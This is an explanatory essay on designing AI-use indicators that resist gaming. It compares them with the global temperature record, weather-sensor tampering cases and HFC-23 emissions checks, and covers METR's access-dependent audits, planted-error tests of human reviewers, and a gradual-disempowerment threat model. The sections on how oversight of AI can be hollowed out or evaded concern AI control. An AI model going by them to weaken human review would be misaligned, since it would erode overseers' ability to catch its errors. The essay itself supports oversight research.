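METR has been unusually open about how its need for access affects its work. In early 2026 it ran a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies had no right to approve the final publication, but until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could withdraw without METR telling anyone. Readers would therefore not know if a fifth company had seen its results and withdrawn.

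METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that METR offered this option partly because it relies on good working relationships with companies. For the same reason, METR objected to redactions only when they seemed important enough. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions and wants clearer disclosure standards in future.

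An evaluator who hopes to be invited back may hold unflattering claims to a stricter standard than flattering ones. Leaving out a claim that is hard to defend is often good editing, and readers can't measure the double standard from the claims that remain. The researchers in Gujarat could measure the auditors' bias because they had a second set of readings.

METR's published work gives some reassurance. METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May, and in November publicly questioned the company's position on its acceleration threshold. Anthropic didn't use its veto in May or October, and it has since given METR more access. In Gujarat, by contrast, auditors under the old rules rarely reported a violation.

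But a company that dislikes an evaluator's findings could still choose a different evaluator next time, or none. Anthropic has committed to independent assessment and also works with SecureBio and Accenture, but it decides which evaluators to admit. In September 2026, Ruberry reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that the company had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. By contrast, a plant under Gujarat's new rules had to admit whichever auditor the draw assigned.

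## Why global temperature is harder to manipulate than AI usage figures

METR can measure Anthropic's progress only if Anthropic gives it access. Measuring global mean temperature doesn't depend on any one organisation's cooperation, even though much policy refers to it. Under the Paris Agreement, governments aim to keep warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Temperature is therefore a natural model for an AI indicator that stays meaningful when used as a target.

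### How scientists calculate the average

Weather stations measure air temperature on land, and ships and buoys measure the temperature of the sea surface. Before averaging the readings, scientists convert each one to an anomaly, which is how far it lies above or below the station's own average over a fixed period. If they averaged the raw readings, adding a station on a cold mountaintop would make the planet seem to cool. NASA's *This is How Scientists Measure Global Temperature* gives the example of Denver and a peak 40 miles away. Their temperatures differ, but when Denver is 2 degrees warmer than normal, so is the peak.

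Scientists can fill the gaps between stations because temperature anomalies are similar over long distances. In NASA's method, a station contributes to the estimate for any place within 1,200 km, with a weight that falls steadily with distance (Lenssen, 2020, *Global surface temperature data*). The final average weights each region by its area, so Europe doesn't count for more than the Sahara just because it has more stations.

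Several groups estimate global temperature separately. The World Meteorological Organization, the United Nations' weather agency, combines eight datasets from institutions in the United States, Europe, Japan and China (WMO, 2026). It puts 2025 at 1.44°C (±0.13°C) above the 1850–1900 average. The year ranked second warmest in two of the datasets and third in the other six.

### What one false station can do

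Berkeley Earth's *Global Temperature Report for 2025*, from a non-profit research group in California, draws on 21,765 weather stations for that year. Suppose someone heats the thermometer at one of them so that it reads 5°C too high all year. Land covers about 29% of the Earth's surface, so if every station counted equally, the global average would rise by

0.29 × 5 / 21,765 ≈ 0.00007°C

Berkeley Earth's margin of error for a recent year is about 0.03°C, roughly 450 times the effect of a year-long 5°C error at one station. To move the average by 0.1°C, someone would have to shift the readings at about 7,500 stations by 1°C for the whole year.

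In practice, an isolated station counts for more because it represents a larger area. A circle with a radius of 1,200 km covers about 0.9% of the Earth's surface. If one station alone determined the estimate for the whole circle, adding a false 5°C to its readings would raise the global average by about 0.04°C, slightly more than the margin of error. This is an upper limit, because any other station, ship or buoy in the circle would reduce the effect.

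Automatic checks would catch many false readings before they reached the average. NOAA, the US agency that maintains a widely used archive of station records, compares each station's monthly figure with those of its neighbours within 500 km and flags any that is too far out of line. Another program adjusts for sudden shifts at one station that its neighbours don't share. NOAA uses it to correct for innocent changes, such as a new thermometer, but it would also correct for a thermometer that someone had deliberately heated. These checks work worst for isolated stations, which also have the most influence on the average, and a small, gradual falsification would be harder to detect than a sudden jump.

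A government could interfere with many stations at once. Russia, the largest country, covers about 3.4% of the Earth's surface. If it lowered every reading by 1°C, the global average would fall by about 0.03°C, which is within the usual margin of error. Its readings would also stop matching those just across its borders.

### What protects the temperature record

Temperature is a physical quantity, so people who disagree about climate policy can still agree on what a thermometer should read. Many organisations own the thermometers, and the data are public. NASA's *GISS Surface Temperature Analysis (GISTEMP v4)* also offers the programs behind its figures for download, so a sceptic can repeat the calculation. Rival groups would notice if one result drifted from the others. Each national weather service supplies only a small part of the global average, whereas an insurer's AI share is whatever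 the insurer reports until somebody checks it.

The eight rival calculations are not fully independent. NASA and NOAA use the same land archive and the same ocean dataset, and Berkeley Earth and Britain's Met Office share a different ocean dataset. An error in the shared data would affect several results. Satellite measurements are a better check, and NASA reports that they match the thermometer records closely.

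Governments can also damage the record by withholding data. In November 2025, NASA warned that the land archive had lacked recent data from various countries since August. Two months later, Ahmed (2026) reported in *NASA reports record heat but omits reference to climate change* that NASA's announcement of the 2025 figure left out the cause of the warming. Zeke Hausfather of Berkeley Earth told Ahmed that federal climate scientists had to censor themselves, but that much of the underlying science continued. NASA still published its figure, so the self-censorship affected the explanation but not the number. If the United States stopped collecting data, the other groups would have larger gaps to fill and their estimates would become less precise, but nobody could easily choose the direction of the error.

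Low stakes probably explain part of the temperature record's reliability. No country pays a fine if the world warms by 1.44°C instead of 1.40°C. In the model of misreporting, k is very high for the global average, but g is close to zero. As with Campbell's Chicago census, few people have had a strong reason to corrupt the record. We can't tell from its history how reliable it would be if a treaty made billions of euros depend on each hundredth of a degree.

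### When money depends on a single sensor

Weather instruments are much easier to corrupt when a payment depends on a few of them. The US government subsidises crop insurance that pays farmers when less rain falls than usual. *Two Southeastern Colorado Farmers Sentenced to Federal Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Colorado) describes how Patrick Esch and Ed Dean Jagers tampered with rain gauges between July 2016 and June 2017 to make the area look drier than it was. Esch covered gauges, filled them with silicone, cut their wires or tipped over their collection buckets. Jagers usually covered them with a disc blade from farm equipment. Both pleaded guilty and went to prison, Esch for two months and Jagers for six. They paid $3.1 million in restitution and $3.5 million to settle civil claims.

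According to The Colorado Sun (2024), more than a dozen repair tickets listed silicone plugs, baking pans and metal plates on gauges across parts of Colorado and Kansas. The local weather office had seen the damage, but its director didn't learn the motive until crop-insurance fraud investigators phoned.

Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that temperature readings at Charles de Gaulle airport in Paris jumped by 4°C on the evening of 6 April and by 5°C on 15 April. Polymarket, a website for betting on real events, used this station to settle bets on the day's highest temperature in Paris. Bets for those two days totalled about $1.4 million, more than double the usual amount on each day. One trader made more than $21,000 on 15 April by betting that the high would not be 18°C. Euronews (2026) reports that another made almost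 €30,000 on 6 April.

Météo-France, the national weather service, inspected the station and filed a police complaint for tampering. The readings from 15 April support its suspicion. The temperature had already begun its evening fall when it rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes, and the humidity dropped sharply, as it would if someone blew hot air at the sensor. An online rumour that someone used a hair dryer remained unverified in late April, and neither outlet named a suspect. Polymarket has since moved its Paris bets to another single station, at Le Bourget airport, which may be harder to reach.

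The spike decided the bets but made no practical difference to the climate record. It raised the day's high from 18.8°C to 21.9°C. If a weather service takes the day's average as the midpoint between its high and low, that average rose by 1.55°C, adding about 0.004°C to the station's yearly average. With equal weights, the global average would rise by about 0.00000006°C. NASA also corrects or leaves out readings from built-up areas, so the effect on its figure might be even smaller.

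### Which years count as normal

Someone who can't alter temperature readings can still dispute the starting point. The 1.5°C limit refers to warming since before industrialisation, but nobody measured global temperature then, so scientists use the 1850–1900 average instead. According to Carbon Brief's *State of the climate*, earlier records cover too few regions for an accurate global figure, although new research has tried to extend the series back to 1781.

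Most of the uncertainty in the headline number comes from the starting point. WMO first calculates how far each dataset lies above its own average for 1981–2010, when measurements were much better. It then adds 0.69°C to every dataset for the warming before that period. This amount is uncertain by 0.12°C, and the total by 0.13°C. The squares of independent uncertainties add up, so the disagreement between the datasets about recent warming contributes only √(0.13² − 0.12²), or 0.05°C.

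Much of the difficulty in estimating total warming comes from the early ocean data. Sailors used to measure the temperature of seawater in buckets they hauled on deck. Later they measured the water that cooled the ship's engines, and now many readings come from buoys. Each method gives slightly different results, and researchers disagree about how to correct for this. Berkeley Earth reports that different groups' estimates of warming since pre-industrial times differ by more than 0.1°C.

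A difference of that size matters near a threshold. NASA puts 2024 at 1.47°C, below the limit, while Berkeley Earth puts it at about 1.52°C. For 2023–2025 as a whole, WMO gives 1.48°C, but GDN Online reports that the European weather centre ECMWF gives 1.5°C. Politicians could cite either figure, as they could with the EU's two measures of AI uptake.

The choice of averaging period leaves even more room for manipulation. The Paris goal concerns long-term warming, so one hot year doesn't breach it. But an average over the past 20 years describes the climate of about ten years ago. At Berkeley Earth's estimated trend of 0.2°C a decade since 1980, that average is about 0.2°C below the current level. WMO's *Global Annual to Decadal Climate Update 2026-2035* (2026) forecasts that single years up to 2030 will fall between 1.3°C and 1.9°C, so a government that wanted to delay admitting failure would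 prefer the long average. Berkeley Earth's smoothed trend has passed 1.4°C and may reach 1.5°C in less than five years.

Choices such as the baseline for global temperature do less damage than the choice of what counts as AI work. A new baseline shifts every year's temperature figure by the same amount, so the rate of warming stays the same, whereas a new unit for AI work can change the trend as well as the level.

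### A lower temperature without lower emissions

A country could also meet a temperature target by cooling the planet without cutting its emissions. Burning coal and oil releases tiny sulphur particles as well as carbon dioxide, and the particles reflect sunlight. According to NASA, which cites the United Nations' climate panel, such particles have kept the planet about 0.4°C cooler than it would otherwise be. New rules in 2020 cut sulphur emissions from large ships by about 85%, and Berkeley Earth thinks cleaner air probably explains some of the unusual warmth since 2023.

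Governments could reverse some of this warming by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Thermometers would still be accurate, and all eight datasets would show the drop in temperature. But carbon dioxide, which people emitted at a record rate in 2025, would keep building up and making the oceans more acidic. If governments later stopped adding particles, much of the hidden warming would soon return.

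Whether this counts as gaming depends on the purpose of the target. If the purpose is to limit harm from heat, part of the improvement is real, because people in a cooler world would suffer fewer deadly heatwaves. If it is to show whether humanity has stopped changing the atmosphere, the cooling is no evidence that it has. Falsifying the measurement would be extremely difficult, but a government with enough aircraft could change the temperature itself. Protections against false readings would not prevent this, because the readings would be accurate.

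### Emissions inventories and one gas that gave them away

National emissions figures lack most of the protection that temperature has. Governments calculate them from data on fuel, factories and farms, and report the results themselves. Outsiders can sometimes check the totals against measurements of the atmosphere. The clearest case is HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that factories produce mainly as an unwanted by-product of making another chemical, HCFC-22.

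China and India, which together made 75% of the world's HCFC-22 in 2017, introduced programmes from 2015 to reduce HFC-23 emissions. *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions* (Stanley, Say and colleagues, 2020) estimated that these measures should have cut global emissions by 87% between 2014 and 2017, but atmospheric measurements showed that emissions had risen.

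Since 2020, an international agreement called the Kigali Amendment has required countries to destroy HFC-23 as far as possible. *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* reports that emissions fell from 17,300 tonnes in 2019 to 14,000 in 2023, but the 2023 figure was five times what countries had reported for 2021. Emissions from eastern China, which makes more HCFC-22 than anywhere else, were also well above the reported amounts.

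Some HFC-23 forms in the air from other gases, but this innocent, uncounted source would explain less than 2% of the gap in 2023. The Scientific Assessment Panel's *SAP Report on HFC 23*, by the scientists who advise the treaty's members, puts the source at less than 220 tonnes that year. *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel* (2025), an industry summary of the panel's findings, puts the unexplained gap at 11,400 to 12,800 tonnes.

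The measurements can show that reports are wrong, but not whether anyone lied. A factory's equipment for destroying the gas might break down, or a government might believe a company's false figures. The check works unusually well for HFC-23 because the gas has few sources. Carbon dioxide is harder to check because forests and oceans absorb and release enormous amounts of it.

AI use leaves no trace in the air, so if every company in a country understated the share of decisions it delegates to AI, no instrument could measure the true total from outside.

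### AI indicators compared with temperature

Some AI-related figures share a few of temperature's protections. Meters record how much electricity data centres use. Labour's share of income, the part of a country's income that workers receive as pay and benefits, might fall if AI replaced many of them.

| | Global temperature | AI's share of a company's work | Surveys of AI adoption | Data-centre electricity | Labour's share of income |
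|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical quantity | yes | no | no | yes | no, but payments leave records |
| Source of the data | thousands of stations, ships and buoys | the company's own records | answers from many firms | meters at each site | payroll, tax and company records |
| Public data | yes, often with the code | rarely | mostly totals | mostly totals | mostly totals |
| Rival calculations | at least eight | very few | some | some | some |
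| Could one interested party set the figure? | no | yes | only its own answer | only for its own sites | a government could press its statistical office |
| What it reveals about human control of AI | nothing | something, if the definition is good | little | almost nothing | something, indirectly |

Of the indicators of AI usage, electricity consumption comes closest to temperature in being hard to manipulate. The company that buys the power wants a low bill and the utility wants payment for every unit, so neither will easily accept a meter that favours the other. A company can escape this check by generating its own power on site. Total consumption also includes data centres that stream films or store photographs. As chips become more efficient, AI could do twice as much work with the same electricity.

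The main weakness of measuring electricity is that a meter can't show who makes the decisions. Suppose two hospitals use the same AI system equally often. In one, doctors form their own opinion first and overrule the system when they disagree. In the other, they accept whatever it recommends. Their AI use would draw the same amount of electricity. A hospital's own records might reveal the difference, but they are also much easier to game than meter readings.

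Better meters won't remove the cause of this trade-off. To control an AI system, people must be able to notice and reverse its bad decisions. Meters record only what happened, so they don't measure whether people could do this if the system went wrong. In most weeks the two hospitals might even make identical decisions, because the AI is usually right.

Labour's share of income is a partial exception. It is fairly hard for one company to distort, because wages appear in payroll records, tax returns and workers' bank accounts. It also partly reflects workers' power, since people whose work others need can bargain or strike. But a fall wouldn't prove that AI was responsible, because the figure also moves with oil prices, rents and the bargaining strength of unions, and statisticians have to decide how much of a self-employed person's income counts as pay.

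### Use that strengthens people and use that weakens them

Suppose every company reported its AI use honestly and in the same way. The figures would still mix up two very different things.

Two towns could both report that they use AI on 100% of planning applications, even though residents have gained influence in one and lost it in the other. In the first town, a planning officer has AI summarise 400 letters from residents, reads the ones that raise new points, and rejects a scheme that would have flooded a street. Without AI, the officer would have read only a handful of the letters. In the second town, AI decides which applications to approve, and the officer who could have questioned its decisions has retired.

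*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* argues that economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people to take part. A state that lives on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to keep them educated, healthy and reasonably content. If it could live on taxes from AI companies instead, that reason would weaken. People might gradually lose influence without any AI system trying to seize power.

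The paper also argues that losses in one area would spread to others. Companies that profit from replacing workers could use the money to influence laws and public opinion, making it harder for voters to slow the replacement. People who refused to hand work to AI would lose out to competitors who did. The paper says this could end in a permanent loss of human control, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

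This is a theory about the future, and the paper acknowledges that earlier waves of technology have usually left people better off. Voters can also keep their legal rights when governments no longer need their labour. Retired people, for example, pay little tax on wages but still have plenty of political influence in most democracies. But even people who think the danger is remote should be wary of treating a rise in AI use as a loss of control, or a fall as a recovery. A law that made the first town stop using AI would lower the national figure but leave the town's residents with less influence.

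### A scale without equal steps

Temperature also has the advantage of equal units, so a rise from 10°C to 11°C is the same amount of warming as a rise from 20°C to 21°C. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no such scale. If one person gets six questions right in a maths test and another gets four, the first is probably better at maths, but it would be absurd to conclude that they are 50% better. Lewis thinks AI benchmarks have the same limit, so they can often show which model is better but not by how much.

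Combining many benchmarks doesn't solve the problem. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which METR used to judge how much Anthropic had sped up, estimates a model's capability from its scores with the formula

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns the result into a score between 0 and 100%. With α set to 1, a model that scores 50% is level with the benchmark, one that scores 27% is one unit below it, and one that scores 88% is two units above. The curve determines these distances, and Lewis points out that other curves can fit the scores equally well.

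A threshold such as Anthropic's factor of two depends on whether the steps in an index are equal. In the earlier example of an index that rose by 10 points a year and then by 19, progress almost doubled only if every point represents the same amount of real improvement. If each of the later points represents half as much, progress slowed slightly, from 10 to 9.5, and even completely honest reporting would not settle which is right.

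METR's estimates of the length of tasks that AI can complete avoid arbitrary units, because minutes are as regular as degrees. But they give a strange result when Lewis takes them literally as a measure of capability. Claude Opus 4.5 could complete 293-minute tasks half the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 could do the same with 719-minute tasks. By that measure, the 426-minute gain between them would exceed all progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty, so steady improvement in the models could look explosive when measured in minutes.

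Lewis's argument has limits, because models usually keep their order whichever curve an analyst chooses. Lewis also concedes that the choice would not much change the index's broad picture. A regulator who only wants to know whether this year's model is more capable than last year's may not need a scale with equal steps. Degrees of temperature aren't equal in every sense either, since the third degree of warming may do more harm than the second.

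Usage shares have regular units, because an hour of work counts the same whoever does it. But equal increases in AI's share can reduce human control by very different amounts. If a hospital raises the share of scans that AI reads alone from 10% to 20%, its radiologists still read most scans and stay in practice. If it raises the share from 90% to 100%, also ten points, it may soon have nobody who can tell when the AI is wrong.

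## Designing AI indicators that keep their meaning under pressure

Regulators can't make an AI indicator as hard to manipulate as global temperature, but they can make particular kinds of gaming less rewarding. Different kinds need different remedies, since one that deters false figures may do nothing about empty reviews. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) recommends "pre-gaming", in which a metric's designers imagine how they would cheat before anyone else can. It also argues that the effort put into preventing gaming should be proportionate to what depends on the metric, since every remedy adds expense or complexity, or reduces fairness.

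### Random audits and the size of the fine

Random audits counter misreporting. An auditor picks companies by lot, works out the true figure and fines a company for each point of the gap. If q is the probability of an audit, P the fine per point and g what the company gains per point, misreporting doesn't pay as long as

q × P > g

If insurers pay a fee of €2,000 for each percentage point of unreviewed AI decisions, and one insurer in ten faces an audit each year, the fine for understating that share must exceed €20,000 per point to make understating unprofitable on average. At €25,000 per point, an insurer that understates its share by 20 points saves €40,000 in fees but has a one-in-ten chance of a €500,000 fine, which costs it €50,000 on average.

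A smaller fine still reduces understatement. In the earlier model, an insurer understated its share by g/k. An expected fine of qP lowers this to (g − qP)/k. With a k of 0.1 and a fine of €10,000 per point, the insurer understates its share by 10 points instead of 20.

The condition assumes that an audit finds every false point. If auditors find only half of them, the fine has to double, and a court may refuse to impose it or the company may be unable to pay. An auditor who checks 400 decisions can also easily be off by five points because of sampling error, which would cost an honest insurer €125,000. If the regulator ignores gaps of less than five points to avoid this, every insurer can safely understate by four points.

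A fine per point is too weak to deter misreporting near a threshold. An insurer at 51% avoids a €20,000 duty by underreporting its figure by one point, and the expected fine for that point is €2,500. The regulator would need a fixed fine of more than €200,000 for reporting a figure on the wrong side of the threshold.

Audits don't help when a company chooses definitions that suit it or when reviewers sign off in bulk. They also fail if the company chooses and pays the auditor, as plants in Gujarat did before the experiment there.

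### Several indicators that are hard to move together

An insurer whose reviewers sign refusals in bulk can report that people review 100% of its refusals. If it must also report review time, based on payroll records, it has to pay for more reviewers to improve that second figure. A third indicator, the share of errors that reviewers catch, gives the insurer a reason to let them read the files.

Issues in Science and Technology recommends "mutually constraining" measures of this kind and opposes merging them into one score. A single score would let the insurer make up for a poor catch rate with a perfect signature count. Manheim adds that even a rough measure of a neglected task can be worth having. When a school is rated only on reading and arithmetic, adding a crude measure of art and science gives it a reason to keep teaching them.

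The benefit of averaging several indicators depends on whether the same manipulation can distort them all. When the insurers' fee doubled in the earlier model, true differences accounted for only half of the variation in their reports. Averaging four indicators with equally large but unrelated distortions would raise that share to 80%. If one manager can edit the records behind all four, the share stays at 50%.

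More indicators also mean more definitions to enforce and more numbers for a company to choose from in a press release, and they don't establish when to act. Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose a set of metrics for automated AI research, with roles for companies, governments and outside researchers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) asks what value of such metrics would indicate excessive risk, and notes that none of the figures Anthropic has reported measures how well its staff understand the research.

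### Definitions from outside, with an expiry date

A company can no longer choose the definition that suits it if somebody else writes it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) criticises AI developers' disclosures of how much research they delegate to AI as sporadic and based on each company's own metrics. It calls for CAISSI, a US government standards centre, to set up a task force to write a minimum reporting standard.

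Outsiders know less about the work, so their definitions may fit it badly. A company can also rearrange its work to suit the definition, for example by splitting each claim into ten trivial decisions. Shared definitions don't guarantee consistent figures either, as the European Union found with its templates for content moderation.

Definitions also become outdated. Issues in Science and Technology proposes that every major evaluation framework should expire unless an independent review finds that it still measures what it was meant to. Signs that a framework is becoming less valid include sudden near-perfect scores, shrinking differences between the best performers, and score gains that don't show up in real outcomes.

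Two of these signs have appeared in airport security. Many airports test the staff who screen bags by projecting pictures of guns and bombs onto the X-ray images they inspect. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million such tests of 728 screeners at a European airport. Over four years, the average hit rate rose and the differences between screeners shrank. For 70% of the variation in scores to reflect real differences between screeners, each person needed 93 tests at first and 189 by the end. The data couldn't show whether the screeners had become better at finding weapons or had only learned to recognise the test pictures. A sign of decay is therefore a reason to investigate, and the right response may be to keep the measure.

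An expiry date interrupts the series and gives companies a regular opportunity to lobby for an easier definition. Measuring under both the old and new definitions for a year would at least show how much of any improvement came from redefining the indicator.

### Measures that companies can't see in advance

A company can't target a measure it doesn't know about. In the Kenyan phone experiment, standard formulas became less accurate once participants learned how they worked. But Manheim warns that secrecy doesn't last. People work out what is measured from who gets rewarded, a request for particular data reveals the measure, and officials whose own performance depends on the results may leak it. Secret measures therefore work best if the regulator uses them once and then replaces them, like exam questions.

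A regulator could instead publish eight possible measures and draw two by lot after the year ends. A company that games one measure benefits only if the draw picks it, so the expected gain falls by three quarters. The drawbacks are that companies get feedback late and that luck affects the result, which many will consider unfair.

A more serious objection to secrecy is that punishing a company under a standard it had no way of knowing violates legal certainty, the principle that people must be able to find out in advance what the law requires. Citizens also can't hold a regulator to account for an unpublished formula, and officials could use one to favour their friends. These are good reasons never to base a fine on a secret standard, but they are much weaker objections to keeping test cases secret when the standard is public. Tax offices, for example, apply public law without announcing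 whose returns they will examine.

A regulator could publish the standard, the pass mark and the rules for drawing test cases, keep only the cases secret, and publish them after the test. If it deposited a sealed copy with a court beforehand, it could later prove that nobody had adjusted the cases to suit the result. Published cases are useless for future tests, so the regulator would have to pay for new ones every year.

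### Figures for learning and figures for enforcement

The remaining remedy is to lower the stakes. Manheim suggests using some metrics only as feedback, for example to pair employees who are doing well with colleagues who are struggling. An employee has less reason to game a figure that leads to help than one that decides a bonus.

The separation is hard to maintain. Britain's phonics check began as a way to find young children at risk of falling behind in reading, but according to Manheim it quickly became a tool for grading teachers and schools. A company asked to share its near misses "for learning only" will expect them to be used against it in the same way, so the promise needs legal force. The law could have a body without enforcement powers collect the figures and publish only industry totals. That body might then learn of a danger at one company and be unable to pass it on. An exception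 for serious danger would solve this, but it would make companies less candid.

Some indicators are suitable only for learning. Benjamin Boudreaux's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (RAND, 2026) suggests tracking how often people override AI and how much time they have to decide. Both could be useful warnings while nothing depends on them. If they became targets, people would reverse AI decisions at random to raise the override rate and leave files open on a screen to make their reviews look longer.

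### An indicator built on planted errors

None of these remedies measures whether reviewers notice mistakes. To test this, an independent body could plant known errors among an AI's recommendations and count how many the reviewers catch. *Human review*, an audit guide from Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, already lists a similar test as an option: "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information. Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring how many planted flaws get past both AI monitors and human reviewers at AI developers, and report that nobody has published such a test of the human reviewers.

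For an insurer, the body could take old claims with a settled answer, change the personal details and attach a wrong recommendation, such as a refusal under an exclusion that doesn't apply. Over a year, it would plant 400 of these in the review queue, along with 400 claims whose recommendations are correct. Reviewers would know that tests happen, but not which claims are tests. At twelve minutes each, the 800 claims would take up less than 1% of ten reviewers' working time.

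The test includes correct recommendations because a reviewer who overturns everything catches every error. Someone who overturns 60% of recommendations at random will catch about 60% of the errors but also overturn about 60% of the correct recommendations, while a careful reviewer might catch 60% of the errors and overturn only 2% of the correct recommendations. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which tested AI reviewers on ten psychology papers with 100 planted errors, did not include this measure of false alarms.

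A catch counts only if it would have led the insurer to pay the claim. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, makes effective oversight depend on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them and whether intervening works. A reviewer whose manager ignores their objections would fail the last condition.

If reviewers catch 60% of the 400 errors, the 95% margin of error is

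1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 400) ≈ 0.048

or about 5 points, so the true rate is probably between 55% and 65%. Halving the margin would take 1,600 planted errors. A rise from 60% to 63% the following year would tell a regulator very little, because the margin on the difference between two such years is nearly 7 points.

The calculation treats the 400 errors as unrelated. If the body wrote only 20 errors and planted 20 versions of each, reviewers would tend to catch or miss all the versions of an error together. Even a correlation of 0.1 between versions would widen the margin to about 8 points.

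The result is also much more reliable for the insurer as a whole than for any one reviewer. With ten reviewers, each would see only 40 planted errors. Buser and colleagues found that a rough comparison of screeners required about 100 tests each, and that the minimum reliability they recommend for results with personal consequences required more than 200 on average. An insurer that dismissed its lowest-scoring reviewer would be acting largely on chance.

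#### Reviewers who recognise the tests

Planted errors are useful only if they look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images. The screeners considered 34% of them unrealistic. Some showed a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. The problem affected 65% of images with a weapon among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with a weapon in a bag.

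Such images are easier to spot, so they inflate the score. Suppose reviewers recognise 20% of the planted claims and always catch those, but catch only half of the rest. The measured rate would be 60%, when the true rate is 50%. Buser and colleagues could check for this because the airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items. Screeners found 79% of those items, a lower rate than for the planted images, though screeners who did better on one test also tended to do better on the other.

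Planted cases can be much harder to recognise. Houston's crime laboratory mixes made-up evidence into its ordinary work. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hund, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that analysts completed 901 such cases between 2015 and 2018 and recognised only 51 as tests. According to a law review article, *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*, case managers stand between the analysts and whoever requests a test, which makes it easier to hide where a case came from. The laboratory needed no substantial budget increase, but the article warns that smaller laboratories without a quality division would struggle to copy the programme.

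One outside body could create the cases for all insurers, so that small insurers wouldn't have to create their own. The defence technology company QinetiQ has created and managed the planted images for British airports for more than 20 years. The body would also have to keep an insurer's software from spotting invented claimants by their missing history, perhaps by altering the recommendation on a real claim instead of inventing a claimant.

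#### Which errors to plant

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, point out that planted errors measure detection only for the kinds of error someone thought to plant. The body should therefore base planted errors on real mistakes, which it can find by having experts recheck a random sample of decisions, including ones nobody appealed. It should also vary how hard the errors are to detect. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* describes a first set of errors so basic that the AI models found them immediately. Some of the harder errors were deletions of information from the papers, which take a careful reader to notice.

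The body should plant some of the errors while any automated checking tool is switched off. In a numerical illustration by Gan and Gan, an organisation with an excellent checker catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works, but only 21.5% when it first fails, because staff have stopped practising. With a less informative checker, the organisation catches 75% when it fails. These figures come from a model, but there is some evidence of the same effect in medicine. After hospitals introduced AI for colonoscopies, doctors found a precancerous growth in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI, down from 28.4% before. The study was observational, so a different mix of patients could explain some of the fall.

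#### Harm to real cases and access to the results

Altering the recommendation on a real claim can hurt a patient if the reviewer misses the error, a risk that made-up claims don't carry. The insurer would have to hold every altered claim until someone had decided it again with the original recommendation. Similarly, an airport screener who spots a planted weapon must inspect the bag again without it. In urgent work, such as emergency medicine, even a short delay could be dangerous, so the body should use only made-up cases.

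Tests can also make reviewers careless about real errors. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who learns that an image contains no planted weapon may wrongly assume the bag is safe. Reviewers should therefore get feedback after a delay, not claim by claim.

The insurer should see which kinds of error its staff miss, so that it can train staff on those errors. The regulator needs the insurer's overall rates and margins but no names. The public should see those rates too, once the body has retired the year's cases. Publishing them makes cheating more tempting, but people whose claims an insurer refuses have a strong interest in knowing whether anyone reads those claims.

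If the law sets a minimum catch rate of 50%, an insurer that scores 48% could easily have a true catch rate above the minimum. The regulator should plant more errors and impose a penalty only if the whole margin of error lies below 50%.

### RAND's minimum for human participation

RAND, an American research organisation, has proposed a different safeguard. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) recommends that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes areas such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. Its model draws on social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions, and counts people in "decisive coalitions", which are groups that can settle an outcome if their members agree.

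On a five-member board that decides by majority, any three members form a decisive coalition, so there are ten possible three-member coalitions. If AI systems hold two of the seats, each of these coalitions includes at least one person, but three of them include only one. A rule that every decisive coalition must include at least two people would therefore allow at most one AI seat.

This is more precise than a general demand for a "human in the loop" because it accounts for voting power. But an organisation could still get round the minimum in several ways.

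| Kind of gaming | How an organisation could get round a minimum of two people |
|---|---|
| Choosing what counts | Class the decision as routine, or call the AI an adviser with no vote |
| Misreporting | Record the vote of someone who took no part |
| Staying just within a threshold | Cut a board of five people to exactly two |
| Empty activity | Have both people approve whatever the AI recommends within seconds |
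| Influencing the check | Appoint independent-minded members only for meetings that an inspector attends |
| Controlling the agenda | Let the AI remove options before people see them |

Manheim gives an example of a limit that became a target. After regulators capped the hours airline crews could work, airlines tried to schedule crews as close to the cap as possible, and some crews may have ended up more overworked than before.

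Moon and Boudreaux themselves say that people can lose influence through agenda control. Suppose a town wants to build a school and AI reduces 60 possible sites to three. Five councillors then vote freely, so the human share of every coalition is 100%, but nobody looked at the other 57 sites. The council could test the shortlist by adding three randomly chosen rejected sites. If councillors often preferred one of those, they would have good reason to distrust the shortlist.

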